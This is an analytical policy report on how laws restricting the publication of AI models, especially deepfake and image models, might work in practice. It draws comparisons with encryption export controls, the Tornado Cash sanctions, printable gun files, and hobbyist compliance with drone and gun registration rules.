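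France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, responded by referring Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

Hugging Face has much more control over these tools than over files that people download. The tools are Spaces, which run on computers that Hugging Face provides, so the company can close one or require its owner to add a filter. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards, so a Space with no filter is now an obvious thing to report. If Hugging Face left one up after a precise complaint, it would find it hard to argue that it had not known.

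However, complainants may not know whom to contact. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed their national regulators for the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are also a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### California's duty on model hosts

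From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit a "GenAI system hosting platform" from knowingly offering a generative system that does not place the hidden disclosures required by the state's AI Transparency Act. The term covers any website or app that lets Californians download a system's code or weights, whether or not it charges. The definition has no size threshold, so it could include a university's file server or a volunteer group's release page as well as Hugging Face.

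Lawmakers passed this duty in 2025, when the Act covered only providers with more than a million monthly users, so it concerned hosts only for a small number of well-known systems. SB 1000 removed the threshold in September 2026, and the August version of the bill left the duty on hosts unchanged. Unless a late amendment narrowed it, the duty now applies to image, video and audio models from developers of every size.

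The Assembly committee's June analysis described removing the threshold as one of several "minor adjustments" and recorded no opposition to the bill. It did not discuss how the change would affect hosts, so legislators may not have noticed that effect.

Hugging Face hosted more than 50,000 text-to-image models in early 2025. Checking them would be difficult because the code that runs a model often adds the watermark, so an inspector could not tell from the weights alone whether the images would carry one. The Act requires disclosures only where they are technically feasible, but it is unclear how a host should judge feasibility for a model it did not build. Hosts should not need to check text-only models, since the Act requires no disclosure in text.

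The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for providers and large online platforms, but TechInformed does not list model hosts among those subject to this rule. Even without daily penalties, a host with 50,000 image models would owe $250 million if a court counted each model as a separate violation and found that the host knew about all of them.

Critics fear that hosts will protect themselves by removing models wholesale, blocking Californians, or accepting uploads only from developers who certify that their model complies. Civitai's withdrawal from the UK shows that a host may well choose to block a whole jurisdiction. But blocking California would be far more damaging for Hugging Face, which has many users at the state's AI companies and universities. Certification seems more likely because it is cheap, although the tick boxes on nudify sites show that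 such promises can mean little.

The word "knowingly" protects hosts that don't know a model breaks the rule, which gives them a reason not to test. A host that tests its models must remove any it finds breaking the rule. It would no longer be able to claim ignorance after the first detailed complaint about a model, so a few persistent complainants could decide which models are removed.

### Displacement and lawful models

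When a host removes a model, someone may upload it elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that users of an anonymous message board shared more tools and files for making sexual deepfakes in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's ban. The researchers call this possible displacement. The evidence is fairly weak because the rise was brief and Civitai began blocking British users in the middle of it.

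Measurements of re-uploaded models are more convincing. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) collected 4,216 working links to models from an anonymous message board. Publishers described 1,451 of these models as sexual, and about 60% of those were adapters for a particular person. Nearly all the sexual models were available in a single archive of models removed from other sites. Hugging Face or Civitai had deleted roughly 900 of these (63%) at least once, but people could still download them.

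The study shows that many removed models survive, but its 63% figure is not the share of all removals that fail. The researchers started from links that people were sharing, so they could not see models that had disappeared completely. People also have more reason to share an archive link for a model that is no longer on Civitai.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* concludes that hosts should focus on preventing publication, because deletion comes too late. This is sensible for a model with a real person's name in the title, but it is harder when the name is missing, because the host has to guess what the file is for. Any check strict enough to catch most abusive models will also reject some lawful ones.

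Suppose a host has 50,000 image models, 4% of which target real people without consent, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The filter would remove 1,800 abusive models and 2,400 lawful ones, so most of the developers who lost a model would have done nothing wrong. The error rates are invented, but the same problem can arise whenever abusive models are a small minority.

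Civitai's ban avoids some of this guesswork by covering every real person's likeness, but it also blocks some lawful work. It would apply even if Dana trained an adapter on photographs of her own face to make a series of self-portraits, and it would also apply to a parody of a politician. Losing this work seems acceptable to prevent serious abuse.

Removing models helps even when copies survive. A person who searches Civitai for an actress out of curiosity will find less, and many will not look elsewhere, though nobody has measured how many. Casual users may also rely more on nudify sites than on downloaded models, since the boys in the school cases that the Californian committee describes used ready-made apps. App stores, search engines and payment firms can do more about these sites and apps than Civitai can.

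Hosts could probably achieve the most by starting with Spaces and with people who repeatedly upload forbidden models. Hugging Face can test a Space by using it, which involves much less guesswork than assessing a file of weights. It could also make a watermark the default in the software developers use to build Spaces, so Dana would comply with the marking rule without having heard of it.

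## What happened when governments restricted the publication of code?

Governments have tried to restrict encryption software, files for 3D-printing guns, and a program that hides cryptocurrency payments. The best-known publishers usually obeyed, but copies remained available in all three cases. The restrictions were more effective at discouraging ordinary users, many of whom settled for a weaker product or gave up when a website closed.

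### Encryption software in the 1990s

For much of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so nobody could export it without a government licence. Officials counted posting its source code (the human-readable text of a program) on the internet as an export, because foreigners could download it. Companies could generally export products with 40-bit keys. There are only about a trillion such keys, and in 1995 a French student found the right one in eight days using borrowed computers.

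In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries. The US Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped it in January 1996 without charging him.

His supporters also found a lawful way around the rule, because it did not cover printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code on paper in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program.

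Other projects kept their encryption work outside the United States. OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Canada, could include strong encryption that its American rivals could not easily export. Debian, which distributes the Linux operating system, kept its encryption packages on a separate server abroad. FreeS/WAN, which encrypted internet traffic, refused code from Americans so that nobody could claim the software had come from the US.

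Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US in June 1999, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 1999 products used strong encryption. This shows that foreign developers could manage without American code, but not how many of the products were created because of the export rules, since demand for encryption was growing anyway. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the US. The strictest controls had been gone for 16 years by then, so the 2016 count is even weaker evidence of their effect.

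Determined criminals could download PGP, but the rules did affect people who were not looking for encryption, such as ordinary online shoppers abroad. Netscape and Microsoft gave foreign users browsers with weaker protection, and most of those users probably never replaced them.

Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption algorithm without applying for a licence, won an appeal on free-speech grounds in 1999. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government had changed the rules. From January 2000, developers of open-source encryption could publish it worldwide if they emailed officials the web address or a copy of the code. In 2021, the Commerce Department dropped this requirement for software that uses standard encryption methods.

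Nobody seems to have published a count of these emails, so the compliance rate is unknown. Debian and the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open-source projects, made the notice part of their procedures. But many programmers who posted small encryption libraries on GitHub had probably never heard of the rule, and there is no well-known prosecution for failing to send the email. If an AI law required a similar notice, organised projects would probably send it and many hobbyists would not.

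The Commerce Department also exempted published weights when it first controlled exports of AI models. The licensing rules it adopted in January 2025 applied to the weights of the most powerful closed models. It announced in May that it would rescind the rules.

Model weights differ from encryption software in two ways. The first is size. At a thousand weights to a page, a model with 8 billion weights would fill eight million pages, so nobody could export it as a book. Size matters less than it did in the 1990s, though, because a home internet connection can now carry files of many gigabytes.

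Frontier models are also harder to replace than encryption software was. A good programmer could write encryption software on an ordinary computer from a published description of the method, but a foreign volunteer who reads a paper about a frontier model would need tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing to reproduce the model. A ban on publishing large American models could therefore have more effect than the encryption rules did, at least until a company elsewhere released something as good. Chinese companies already release strong open-weight models, so hobbyists might not have to wait long.

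### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Anyone can look up payments on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Tornado Cash gives users some privacy by mixing their money. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later, she proves she knows one of the pool's codes without revealing which, and withdraws the money to a new address. If 1,000 people have each paid 1 ETH into the pool and there are no other clues, an outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching her withdrawal to the right deposit.

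The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum network. In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers gave up the ability to change the pools, so they could not switch them off even if a court ordered it.

On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, alleging that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Its users included North Korea's Lazarus Group. Americans could no longer use the service, but it was unclear whether they could still share its code. GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon published a copy for teaching and research. In September, the Treasury said that Americans could still publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it.

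Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) compared average weekly activity on Ethereum before and after the announcement, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. Deposits fell from 1,184 a week to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%.

Other estimates are higher. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits fell by about 83% in the first weeks. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, report a fall of more than 90% within a month on Ethereum and two other networks. They also state that Ethereum averaged over 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. That can't be the average for the whole period, because they count only about 202,000 deposits from the launch to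 June 2025, which would take only about a year at that rate. The 72% estimate therefore seems safer for the long-term effect.

Tornado Cash's smart contracts worked as well after the sanctions as before. But the service's main websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments connected with it. People could still reach the contracts by typing commands, but having to do so put off many casual users. Others probably worried that an exchange would later refuse their money.

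A mixer also becomes less useful when people leave, because it has fewer deposits to hide each user among. The two research teams disagree about how far this happened. Brownworth and colleagues found that after the initial withdrawals, the amount held in every Ethereum pool except the largest rose above its earlier average. Cristodaro and colleagues claim that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their money within 18 months and kept shrinking. However, their own totals suggest a smaller decline, since subtracting withdrawals from deposits leaves about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, compared with just over 200,000 before the sanctions.

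These figures are not compliance rates, because the sanctions mainly bind Americans and nobody knows how many Tornado Cash users were American. For this reason, Brownworth and colleagues describe refusing to process the payments as "cooperation" rather than compliance. The counts also leave out most copies of Tornado Cash and other mixers, so some of the fall could be users switching to those services. Activity at one rival did rise in August 2022, but only by a tiny amount.

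### The companies that processed the payments

Several kinds of business decide which payments Ethereum records. Builders assemble waiting payments into blocks, relays pass the blocks on, and proposers choose which block to add to the permanent record. Any of them can refuse to handle payments that involve Tornado Cash.

According to the tracking site MEV Watch, relays that promised to exclude sanctioned payments handled almost 80% of blocks in November 2022 but under half by the following February. *SoK* (2022), a review of this market, found that of four relays that claimed to comply with the sanctions, only Flashbots had excluded every sanctioned payment before 8 November 2022. When the Treasury updated its sanctions list that day, none of the four adapted promptly.

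Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash payments mostly rose from September 2022, while Ethereum users were challenging the sanctions in court. A federal judge upheld the sanctions on 17 August 2023, and within weeks builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including the payments. Some had apparently been waiting to find out whether the sanctions were lawful.

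Even this had little effect on the total share of blocks with Tornado Cash payments. After the ruling, that share was about 0.18 percentage points lower than the earlier trend, and the statistical evidence for the drop is weak. Excluding two builders, Titan and Faith, the drop was 0.79 points. Titan built only about a tenth of all blocks, but it included payments that others refused. Users might have to wait a little longer, but earlier research cited in the paper measured the delay in seconds.

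The two largest proposers, who together handled about 40% of blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash payments throughout. Those blocks paid 15% to 23% less in fees, so extra money does not explain their behaviour. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a Liberty Street Economics article by two of the researchers, concludes that large proposers value resistance to censorship. That may be right, but a proposer who automatically took the best offer without checking the contents would have behaved in much the same way.

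Model hosting could work similarly, since one willing host is enough to keep a model available.

### The developers in court

In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law let it block foreigners' property, but nobody could own or control a smart contract that its makers could no longer change. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues report that use had not recovered by June, but three months is a short time for people to return to a service they once risked prosecution for using.

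Prosecutors continued to pursue the developers. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025, a US jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions (Mayer Brown, 2025). Storm faces up to five years in prison for that conviction.

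Prosecutors argue that Storm not only wrote code but also ran and updated the service, and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. His lawyers reply that knowing about misuse does not prove criminal intent. They also claim that the government's theory would make publishing decentralised software a crime, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*.

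At a hearing in April 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. A prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* also reports that a Justice Department official had said that writing code without malicious intent is not a crime. The department still wanted to retry Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm on the two undecided charges. In August, Failla moved that trial from October to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). She had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal.

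The distinction between writing code and running a service is likely to matter for AI too. A volunteer who uploads weights and never touches them again is much more like an author than Storm was. Dana, the illustrator in Toronto, runs a Space as well as publishing her weights, so she can switch it off or add a filter if she learns that someone is abusing it. Prosecutors could more easily argue that she was responsible for any abuse after that. The fees Storm earned also made his case worse, and most hobbyists earn none.

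The drop in Tornado Cash's use is a weaker guide to what would happen with AI models. Tornado Cash depends on other people's deposits, an exchange that will accept the money afterwards and a network to process the payments. A downloaded model needs none of these, although people who use very large models may depend on a cloud company that a government could pressure.

### Files for printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, published files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator in May 2013. By the company's count, people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them was an illegal arms export. The company complied, but users had already put copies on The Pirate Bay and other sites.

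Defense Distributed sued, and in 2018 the department agreed to let it publish. A group of states persuaded a federal judge to block the agreement. New Jersey's attorney general also ordered the company to stop publishing printable gun files for use by the state's residents. The company removed the files from its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead, according to the appeal court's opinion in the resulting case, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026).

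That November, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who was not registered or licensed as a manufacturer. Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020 but began screening visitors. It excludes everyone outside the United States and people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. It probably excludes people abroad because federal export rules also restrict the posting of ready-to-print gun files.

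A company can therefore fight a law for years and still comply with it. Defense Distributed had a known address, a product to sell and a lawsuit that openly breaking the law would have made harder to win. People who reposted its files anonymously had much less to lose.

The takedown's effect on downloads is unknown. The company's count covers only the first two days on its own site, and nobody seems to have tracked all the copies afterwards. Designers using pseudonyms have since published designs for more capable guns, so the takedown did not end the publication of gun designs. It might still have reduced downloads by people who were curious after seeing the file on the news.

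States are still trying to control the files. Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights publication, reports that California has taken action against file hosts in other states and that other legislatures are considering similar laws.

A small adapter is the closest match in AI to a gun file. Both can be only a few megabytes, so they are easy to copy, and a skilled hobbyist can make either at home. Removing one designer's work achieves little if hundreds of others can produce a replacement.

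However, printing a gun requires a printer, suitable materials and some skill, and it produces an object that police can find. New Jersey also prohibits printing one without a licence. By contrast, anyone with a suitable computer can run an adapter privately in minutes, so the authorities may not learn of it until the user shares a picture.

Developers could also screen visitors to a model's page by location, as Defense Distributed does, but a visitor can disguise where he is.

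### Does free-speech law protect model weights?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. The encryption cases gave weaker legal support to the common developer slogan "code is speech" than its wording suggests.

In Bernstein's case, two of three judges accepted that encryption source code was expressive, partly because cryptographers used it to explain and test their ideas. They did not decide whether the same was true of object code, the version a computer runs and people can't normally read. In 2000, another appeals court went further in a case brought by a professor, Peter Junger, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

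In 2001, a third appeals court accepted that programmers could communicate through both source code and object code, but still upheld a ban on a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The judges reasoned that the ban was aimed at what the program did, not at any ideas it expressed.

The court in the New Jersey gun case took a narrower view of code in February 2026. Krause, writing for three judges, held that purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that kicking someone in the shins communicates the idea of a kick very well but is still not protected speech. To decide whether particular code is covered, a court must now consider:

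- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating, and with whom;
- whether it is meant to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The judges did not apply this test to the gun files. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained which files the law covered or what they expressed, and had turned down a chance to add those details. A better-prepared publisher might still show that its files are expressive, so Everytown Law, part of a gun-control group, goes too far in saying the ruling confirms that states can restrict such files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even argues that the decision improved technology companies' chances, since the court accepted that some code is speech.

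Weights would be a difficult case under this test. Nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, so weights look more like object code or a machine part. But researchers publish weights so others can study them. A non-profit laboratory that also releases its training code and data could argue that the whole package communicates its research. An anonymous uploader whose adapter only makes nude pictures of one actress would have a much weaker argument. Training code and model cards are easier to defend than weights, because people write them for other people to read.

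The ruling binds only federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Courts in California and New York could treat weights differently. The Tornado Cash appeal gives little guidance either, because the judges decided it on the meaning of property, not free speech.

Most AI laws in force require a label, a report or a summary, but do not forbid anyone to publish a model. They are more like the encryption notice requirement of 2000 than the licence requirement it replaced. A developer could still object that the government was forcing her to say something, but that is a different argument from claiming that model weights are speech. California's coming rule for model hosts and the emergency power in the proposed FRONTIER Act are closer to bans, because both could stop a model from being distributed.

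In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey first declined to respond, but the Court then requested a response, which usually means that at least one justice is interested. The docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (Supreme Court, 2026) shows that the state filed its response on 25 November and lists no decision yet on whether the Court will hear the case.

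## How many hobbyists comply when told to register or fit safety equipment?

Hobbyists mostly comply when the product they buy already does what the law requires, but they comply much less often when they have to file a form or fit a part themselves. Many new drones sold in the United States broadcast their identity without the owner doing anything. Gun owners in New York registered perhaps 4% of the rifles and other weapons that a 2013 law covered. Both statements are uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many drones or guns there are.

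### The drone register

In December 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring hobbyists to register if they flew a drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds. Registration cost $5, took a few minutes online and covered all of a person's drones. Nearly 300,000 people registered in the first month, when the FAA refunded the fee.

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, sued over the FAA's registration requirement because a 2012 statute had barred the agency from making new rules for model aircraft. A federal appeals court agreed with him in May 2017. By then, about 820,000 people had registered. The FAA offered refunds and let hobbyists delete their records. Congress restored the requirement that December.

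The official count of hobbyists who comply with drone registration is uncertain. Hobbyists had registered more than 1.66 million times by the end of 2025, according to the FAA's 2026 drone forecast, but most of those registrations have lapsed, leaving only about 323,000 current registrants. In April 2025, the FAA had told university researchers that there were 456,169 recreational registrations. The register was shrinking by about 2,900 a month that year, which explains only a small part of the difference.

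The number who should have registered is much harder to find. The FAA gives three estimates of the recreational fleet in 2025:

- The low estimate, 0.41 million drones, assumes that each current registrant has 1.16.
- The high estimate, 1.93 million, applies the same ratio to everyone who has ever registered.
- The main estimate, 1.55 million, uses a survey that asked registrants how many drones they fly.

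The main estimate, given as 1.59 million in the forecast's text, looks too high. Multiplying the survey averages it reports by the number of registrants gives only about 0.96 million. A more basic problem is that all three estimates leave out people who bought a drone and never registered, so they cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate.

Another FAA count allows a rough estimate of what share of hobbyists register. Every recreational flyer must pass a free online safety test, and people had earned more than 1.25 million certificates by 2025. If all of them still flew drones heavy enough to register, the 323,000 current registrants would be 26% of the total. The true rate is probably higher, because many people with certificates, which never expire, must have given up flying, and because hobbyists with very light drones must take the test but do not have to register. However, people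 who ignored both requirements appear in neither count, and including them would lower the rate.

### Drones that identify themselves

The Remote ID rule requires most drones to broadcast a serial number, their position and the position of the pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal with a phone, but only the FAA can match the number to an owner, and it can tell the police who the owner is. Pilots can buy a drone with the equipment built in, attach a separate module, or fly without either at an approved site.

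The Remote ID requirement took effect in September 2023, but the FAA held off enforcing it until March 2024 because modules were scarce and it had a backlog of applications for approved sites. ASSURE is a group of universities that does research for the FAA. Its *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) reports that 30.5% of recreational registrations listed Remote ID equipment in April 2025, compared with 50% of those under Part 107, the rules for commercial and other non-recreational flying.

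These figures probably understate how many hobbyists comply when they fly. A hobbyist might buy a new drone that broadcasts correctly but forget to add its serial number to her registration. Others have stopped flying, or fly only at approved sites. In the FAA's survey, 26% of active recreational flyers made at least half their flights at designated sites. If none of them needed the equipment, the 30.5% would rise to about 41%. That adjustment may be too large, because the survey overrepresented people with three or more registered drones.

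Few owners seem to have fitted the equipment themselves. Only about 24% of the recreational registrations with Remote ID listed a module, or roughly 7% of all recreational registrations. The share was even lower when Rupprecht Law checked larger registered drones from four manufacturers, including DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market. Of more than 4,600 without approved built-in equipment, only 18 appeared to have a module. Many drones of this size spray crops, so their owners are mostly businesses, which can afford a module, rather than hobbyists. Register entries can also be out of date.

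### What sensors on the ground can measure

A field study could settle the question by detecting every drone in an area and checking how many were broadcasting, but no one seems to have published one. ASSURE's sensors pick up only drones that broadcast, so they miss pilots who ignore the rule. They also have a short range, with about two-thirds of the messages coming from within a mile. The FAA considered making drones report over the internet, which would have made counting much easier, but dropped the idea after public opposition and technical problems.

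Sales figures allow a very rough estimate of the share of drones that broadcast. A later ASSURE study used 166 sensors at 64 locations (DroneXL, 2026), and over 96% of the drones it detected were made by DJI (Unmanned Airspace). DroneXL puts DJI's share of sales at 76% to 90%. If every DJI drone broadcast and people flew all brands equally often, only 13% to 38% of other makers' drones would be broadcasting, and the overall rate would be between 79% and 94%. This is closer to a ceiling than an average, because some older DJI drones do not broadcast. Sales shares may also not match what people fly.

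The later study detected DJI's Mini 4 Pro more often than any other model, at 19% of the total. It weighs less than 250 grams, so people who fly it for fun generally don't have to register it or use Remote ID. Many of its owners therefore broadcast when the law doesn't require them to, because DJI built the drone that way.

Owners can also break the rule without knowing it because of equipment fitted at the factory. SkySafe, a company that sells drone detection, found that 43% of the Parrot drones it detected broadcasting used identifiers in the wrong format, based on an older French standard. In December 2025, American regulators stopped approving new foreign-made drones, so hobbyists who want a new model may increasingly turn to smaller manufacturers or build their own.

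The sensors are better at measuring whether identifiable pilots obey other rules. ASSURE's first study recorded the maximum height of 6,037 flights at five locations and found that 77.5% stayed within the usual 400-foot limit. Some of the rest may have been legal, since commercial pilots can fly higher near tall structures or with special permission. But many were probably illegal recreational flights by people who were broadcasting their own location.

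Compliance was much lower for a duty that pilots had to remember before each flight. Before Remote ID began, Embry-Riddle researchers found that 19 of 271 drone flights (7%) near Daytona Beach had FAA approval for the place and time (General Aviation News, 2020). They detected only DJI drones, and one busy area near an airport may not represent the country.

Drone pilots had little reason to expect enforcement. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report by the investigative office of Congress, found that the police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID. GAO later confirmed that, by January 2026, the FAA had built a tool that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration. In April, the FAA introduced a programme of faster penalties called DETER, according to DroneLife. It is too early to say whether either has changed how people fly.

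### Gun registers in three states

Gun registers are a much harder test of compliance, because many owners object to registration itself. New York, Connecticut and Illinois all banned sales of what they call assault weapons, mostly semi-automatic guns with certain military-style features. People who already owned one could keep it if they registered it by a deadline.

| State and deadline | Registered | Estimated total | Implied rate |
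|---|---|---|---|
| New York, April 2014 | 44,485 guns, by mid-2015 | About 1 million guns | 4% |
| Connecticut, January 2014 | About 50,000 guns | 100,000 to 400,000 guns | 13% to 50% |
| Illinois, January 2024 | 29,357 people | 240,000 to 480,000 people | 6% to 12% |

New York's police published their registration count only after a lawsuit. The estimate of one million comes from gun groups, which opposed the law and had an interest in showing that people were defying it. If the true total were half as large, the registration rate would still be 9%.

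Connecticut's range is wider because estimates of its unregistered guns vary so much. In 2014, the *Hartford Courant* reported that there were probably well above 50,000 and perhaps as many as 350,000. Adding the 50,000 registered guns gives the totals in the table, which imply that owners registered between about an eighth and a half of the guns.

Illinois requires gun owners to hold a state card. About 2.4 million people had one, and newspapers reported that only 1.2% of them had registered anything by the deadline. The 1.2% is not a compliance rate, because most cardholders probably owned nothing the law covered. A 2022 poll by *The Washington Post* and Ipsos found that about a fifth of American gun owners had an AR-15-style rifle. The table is based on the assumption that between a tenth and a fifth of Illinois cardholders owned a covered gun. The law also covers some other guns and accessories,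 so the share who had something to register could be higher.

The table supports only rough conclusions. Even under generous assumptions, most owners in New York and Illinois probably did not register. In Connecticut, the share who registered could be anywhere from a small minority to about half.

### Why people are missing from a register

Mass refusal explains some of the low count. Gun owners in New York burned registration forms in public, and several county sheriffs said they would not enforce the law. Many owners believed that a register would help the government confiscate their guns later, so they saw much more at stake than the time it took to fill in a form.

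Other owners did not register for reasons that had little to do with protest:

- Some had never heard of the duty or did not realise that their gun counted. New York's law expected this and gave people who had unknowingly failed to register a warning and 30 days to do so.
- Some missed the deadline. Connecticut received a few hundred applications late.
- Some sold the gun to a dealer or someone in another state, or stored it there.
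- Some replaced parts, such as the grip or stock, so that the gun no longer met the legal definition.
- Some waited to see whether a court would strike the law down. A federal judge did rule against the Illinois law in November 2024, although an appeals court kept it in force while the state appealed.

Estimates based on past sales still include guns that owners lawfully sold, moved or altered, even though those owners had complied. If Connecticut had 400,000 covered guns before the law and owners sold or altered 100,000 of them, the 50,000 registrations would represent 17% of the guns that still needed registering, compared with 13% of the original total. Nobody recorded how many guns left the state or were altered, so the correction could be much larger or smaller.

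Surveys cannot easily supply the missing figures, because people are reluctant to tell a stranger on the telephone that they own an illegal gun. With drones, the FAA could avoid this problem by checking how many of the serial numbers that sensors detect are in its register. ASSURE recommended a simpler check, comparing the models people register with the models its sensors detect, and thought it highly likely that the register was lagging behind.

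### Amateur biology

Amateur biologists have mostly worked without a register or a special licence. They genetically modify bacteria, test food for DNA or try to make cheap insulin, often in community laboratories such as Genspace in New York. American law restricts dangerous pathogens, but the main federal guidelines on genetic engineering generally apply to institutions that receive government research money, and most community laboratories receive none.

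In 2011, groups of amateur biologists in Europe and North America drafted codes of ethics that ask people to work safely, openly and for peaceful purposes. Nobody has to sign the codes, and no inspector checks whether people follow them. Community laboratories have more influence than the codes, because they can require safety training and exclude a member who ignores it. Amateurs could also send questions to professional biosafety officers through a free online service.

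The FBI tried to build trust with the same community. Amateurs had reason to be nervous, because in 2004 the bureau had investigated the artist Steve Kurtz for bioterrorism after police found laboratory equipment in his home. He was eventually charged over how he had obtained harmless bacteria, but the charges were dropped. From about 2009, agents visited laboratories, attended conferences and encouraged people to report anything suspicious. Some amateurs, particularly Europeans, were wary of becoming informants.

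This approach may have worked well, but its compliance rate is unknown. In a 2013 survey by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, only 8% of the 305 respondents said they worked exclusively at home. This is mildly reassuring, since people in shared laboratories can notice each other's mistakes. But people who follow the community's news and answer surveys are probably more careful than those who do not, and the survey could not show how respondents actually worked.

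Germany is stricter and allows genetic engineering only in approved facilities. In 2017, its consumer protection office warned that people who used gene-editing kits at home could be fined up to €50,000. Bavarian officials also found disease-causing bacteria in kits from an American company that were supposed to contain a harmless strain, so even careful amateurs could have been handling dangerous bacteria without knowing it.

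### What makes the difference

The cases differ in several ways at once, so they cannot show how much each feature matters.

| | Drone registration | Remote ID | Gun registers | Amateur biology codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | $5 and a few minutes | None if built in; often $100 or more for a module | A form, plus fear of confiscation | Training and some inconvenience |
| Can others see a violation? | Only if someone checks | Yes, with the right equipment nearby | Rarely, if the gun stays at home | In a shared laboratory, but not at home |
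| Political identity | Weak | Weak, with some privacy objections | Very strong | Moderate; many value openness and independence |
| Benefit to the person complying | Little beyond staying legal | Access to more places to fly | Legal possession of the gun | Personal safety and access to a laboratory |
| Does it arrive compliant? | No | Usually, with new drones | No | Sometimes, with kits |

Cost alone explains little of the non-compliance. Registering a drone or filling in a gun registration form is cheap, yet many owners with thousands of dollars' worth of rifles did not register them. Political identity is a more plausible explanation for why gun owners did not register, but it cannot explain the crop sprayers without modules or the flights near Daytona Beach, since there is no large movement in favour of unapproved drone flights. Most of those pilots had probably not thought about the rule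 or did not expect anyone to check.

The strongest contrast is between built-in and added equipment, because the Remote ID rule covers both, with the same legal purpose and penalties. Most buyers of new drones get Remote ID without choosing to, but few owners of older drones have added a module. Some of those older drones are unused, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks.

### How far a model publisher resembles them

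A hobbyist who publishes an AI model is most like a drone pilot. She probably has no strong political objection to marking her pictures, and a watermark added by default would be like the equipment built into a new DJI drone. Dana, the illustrator in Toronto, has to add the watermark herself, so she is closer to the owner of an old drone who needs to add a module.

The comparison with drones fails once other people download Dana's model. DJI controls the software in its drones, and most owners cannot easily change it, but Dana's watermark is easy to remove. Her model can also be copied thousands of times.

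Model publishers resemble gun owners when a new rule covers something they already have and they suspect it will lead to a ban. A duty to register every model with its guardrails removed would probably meet similar resistance, especially from people who removed them on principle. But publishers are much easier to find than owners of unregistered guns, because they want strangers to find their models, while a gun can stay hidden for decades and still be useful to its owner. Someone who only keeps such models on a home computer is more like the gun owner, but the main AI safety laws do not require that person to register.

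Amateur biologists, like open-source developers, learn from each other in public, value openness and tend to distrust officials who threaten them. A code of conduct and a free advice service could therefore help volunteers who want to document a model properly. But biology has safeguards that AI lacks. Amateurs who handle bacteria carelessly may make themselves ill, so they have a selfish reason to be careful. They also need materials, and many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily screen orders. Someone who makes an AI model adapter for generating fake nude images of strangers harms other people and needs no special supplies.

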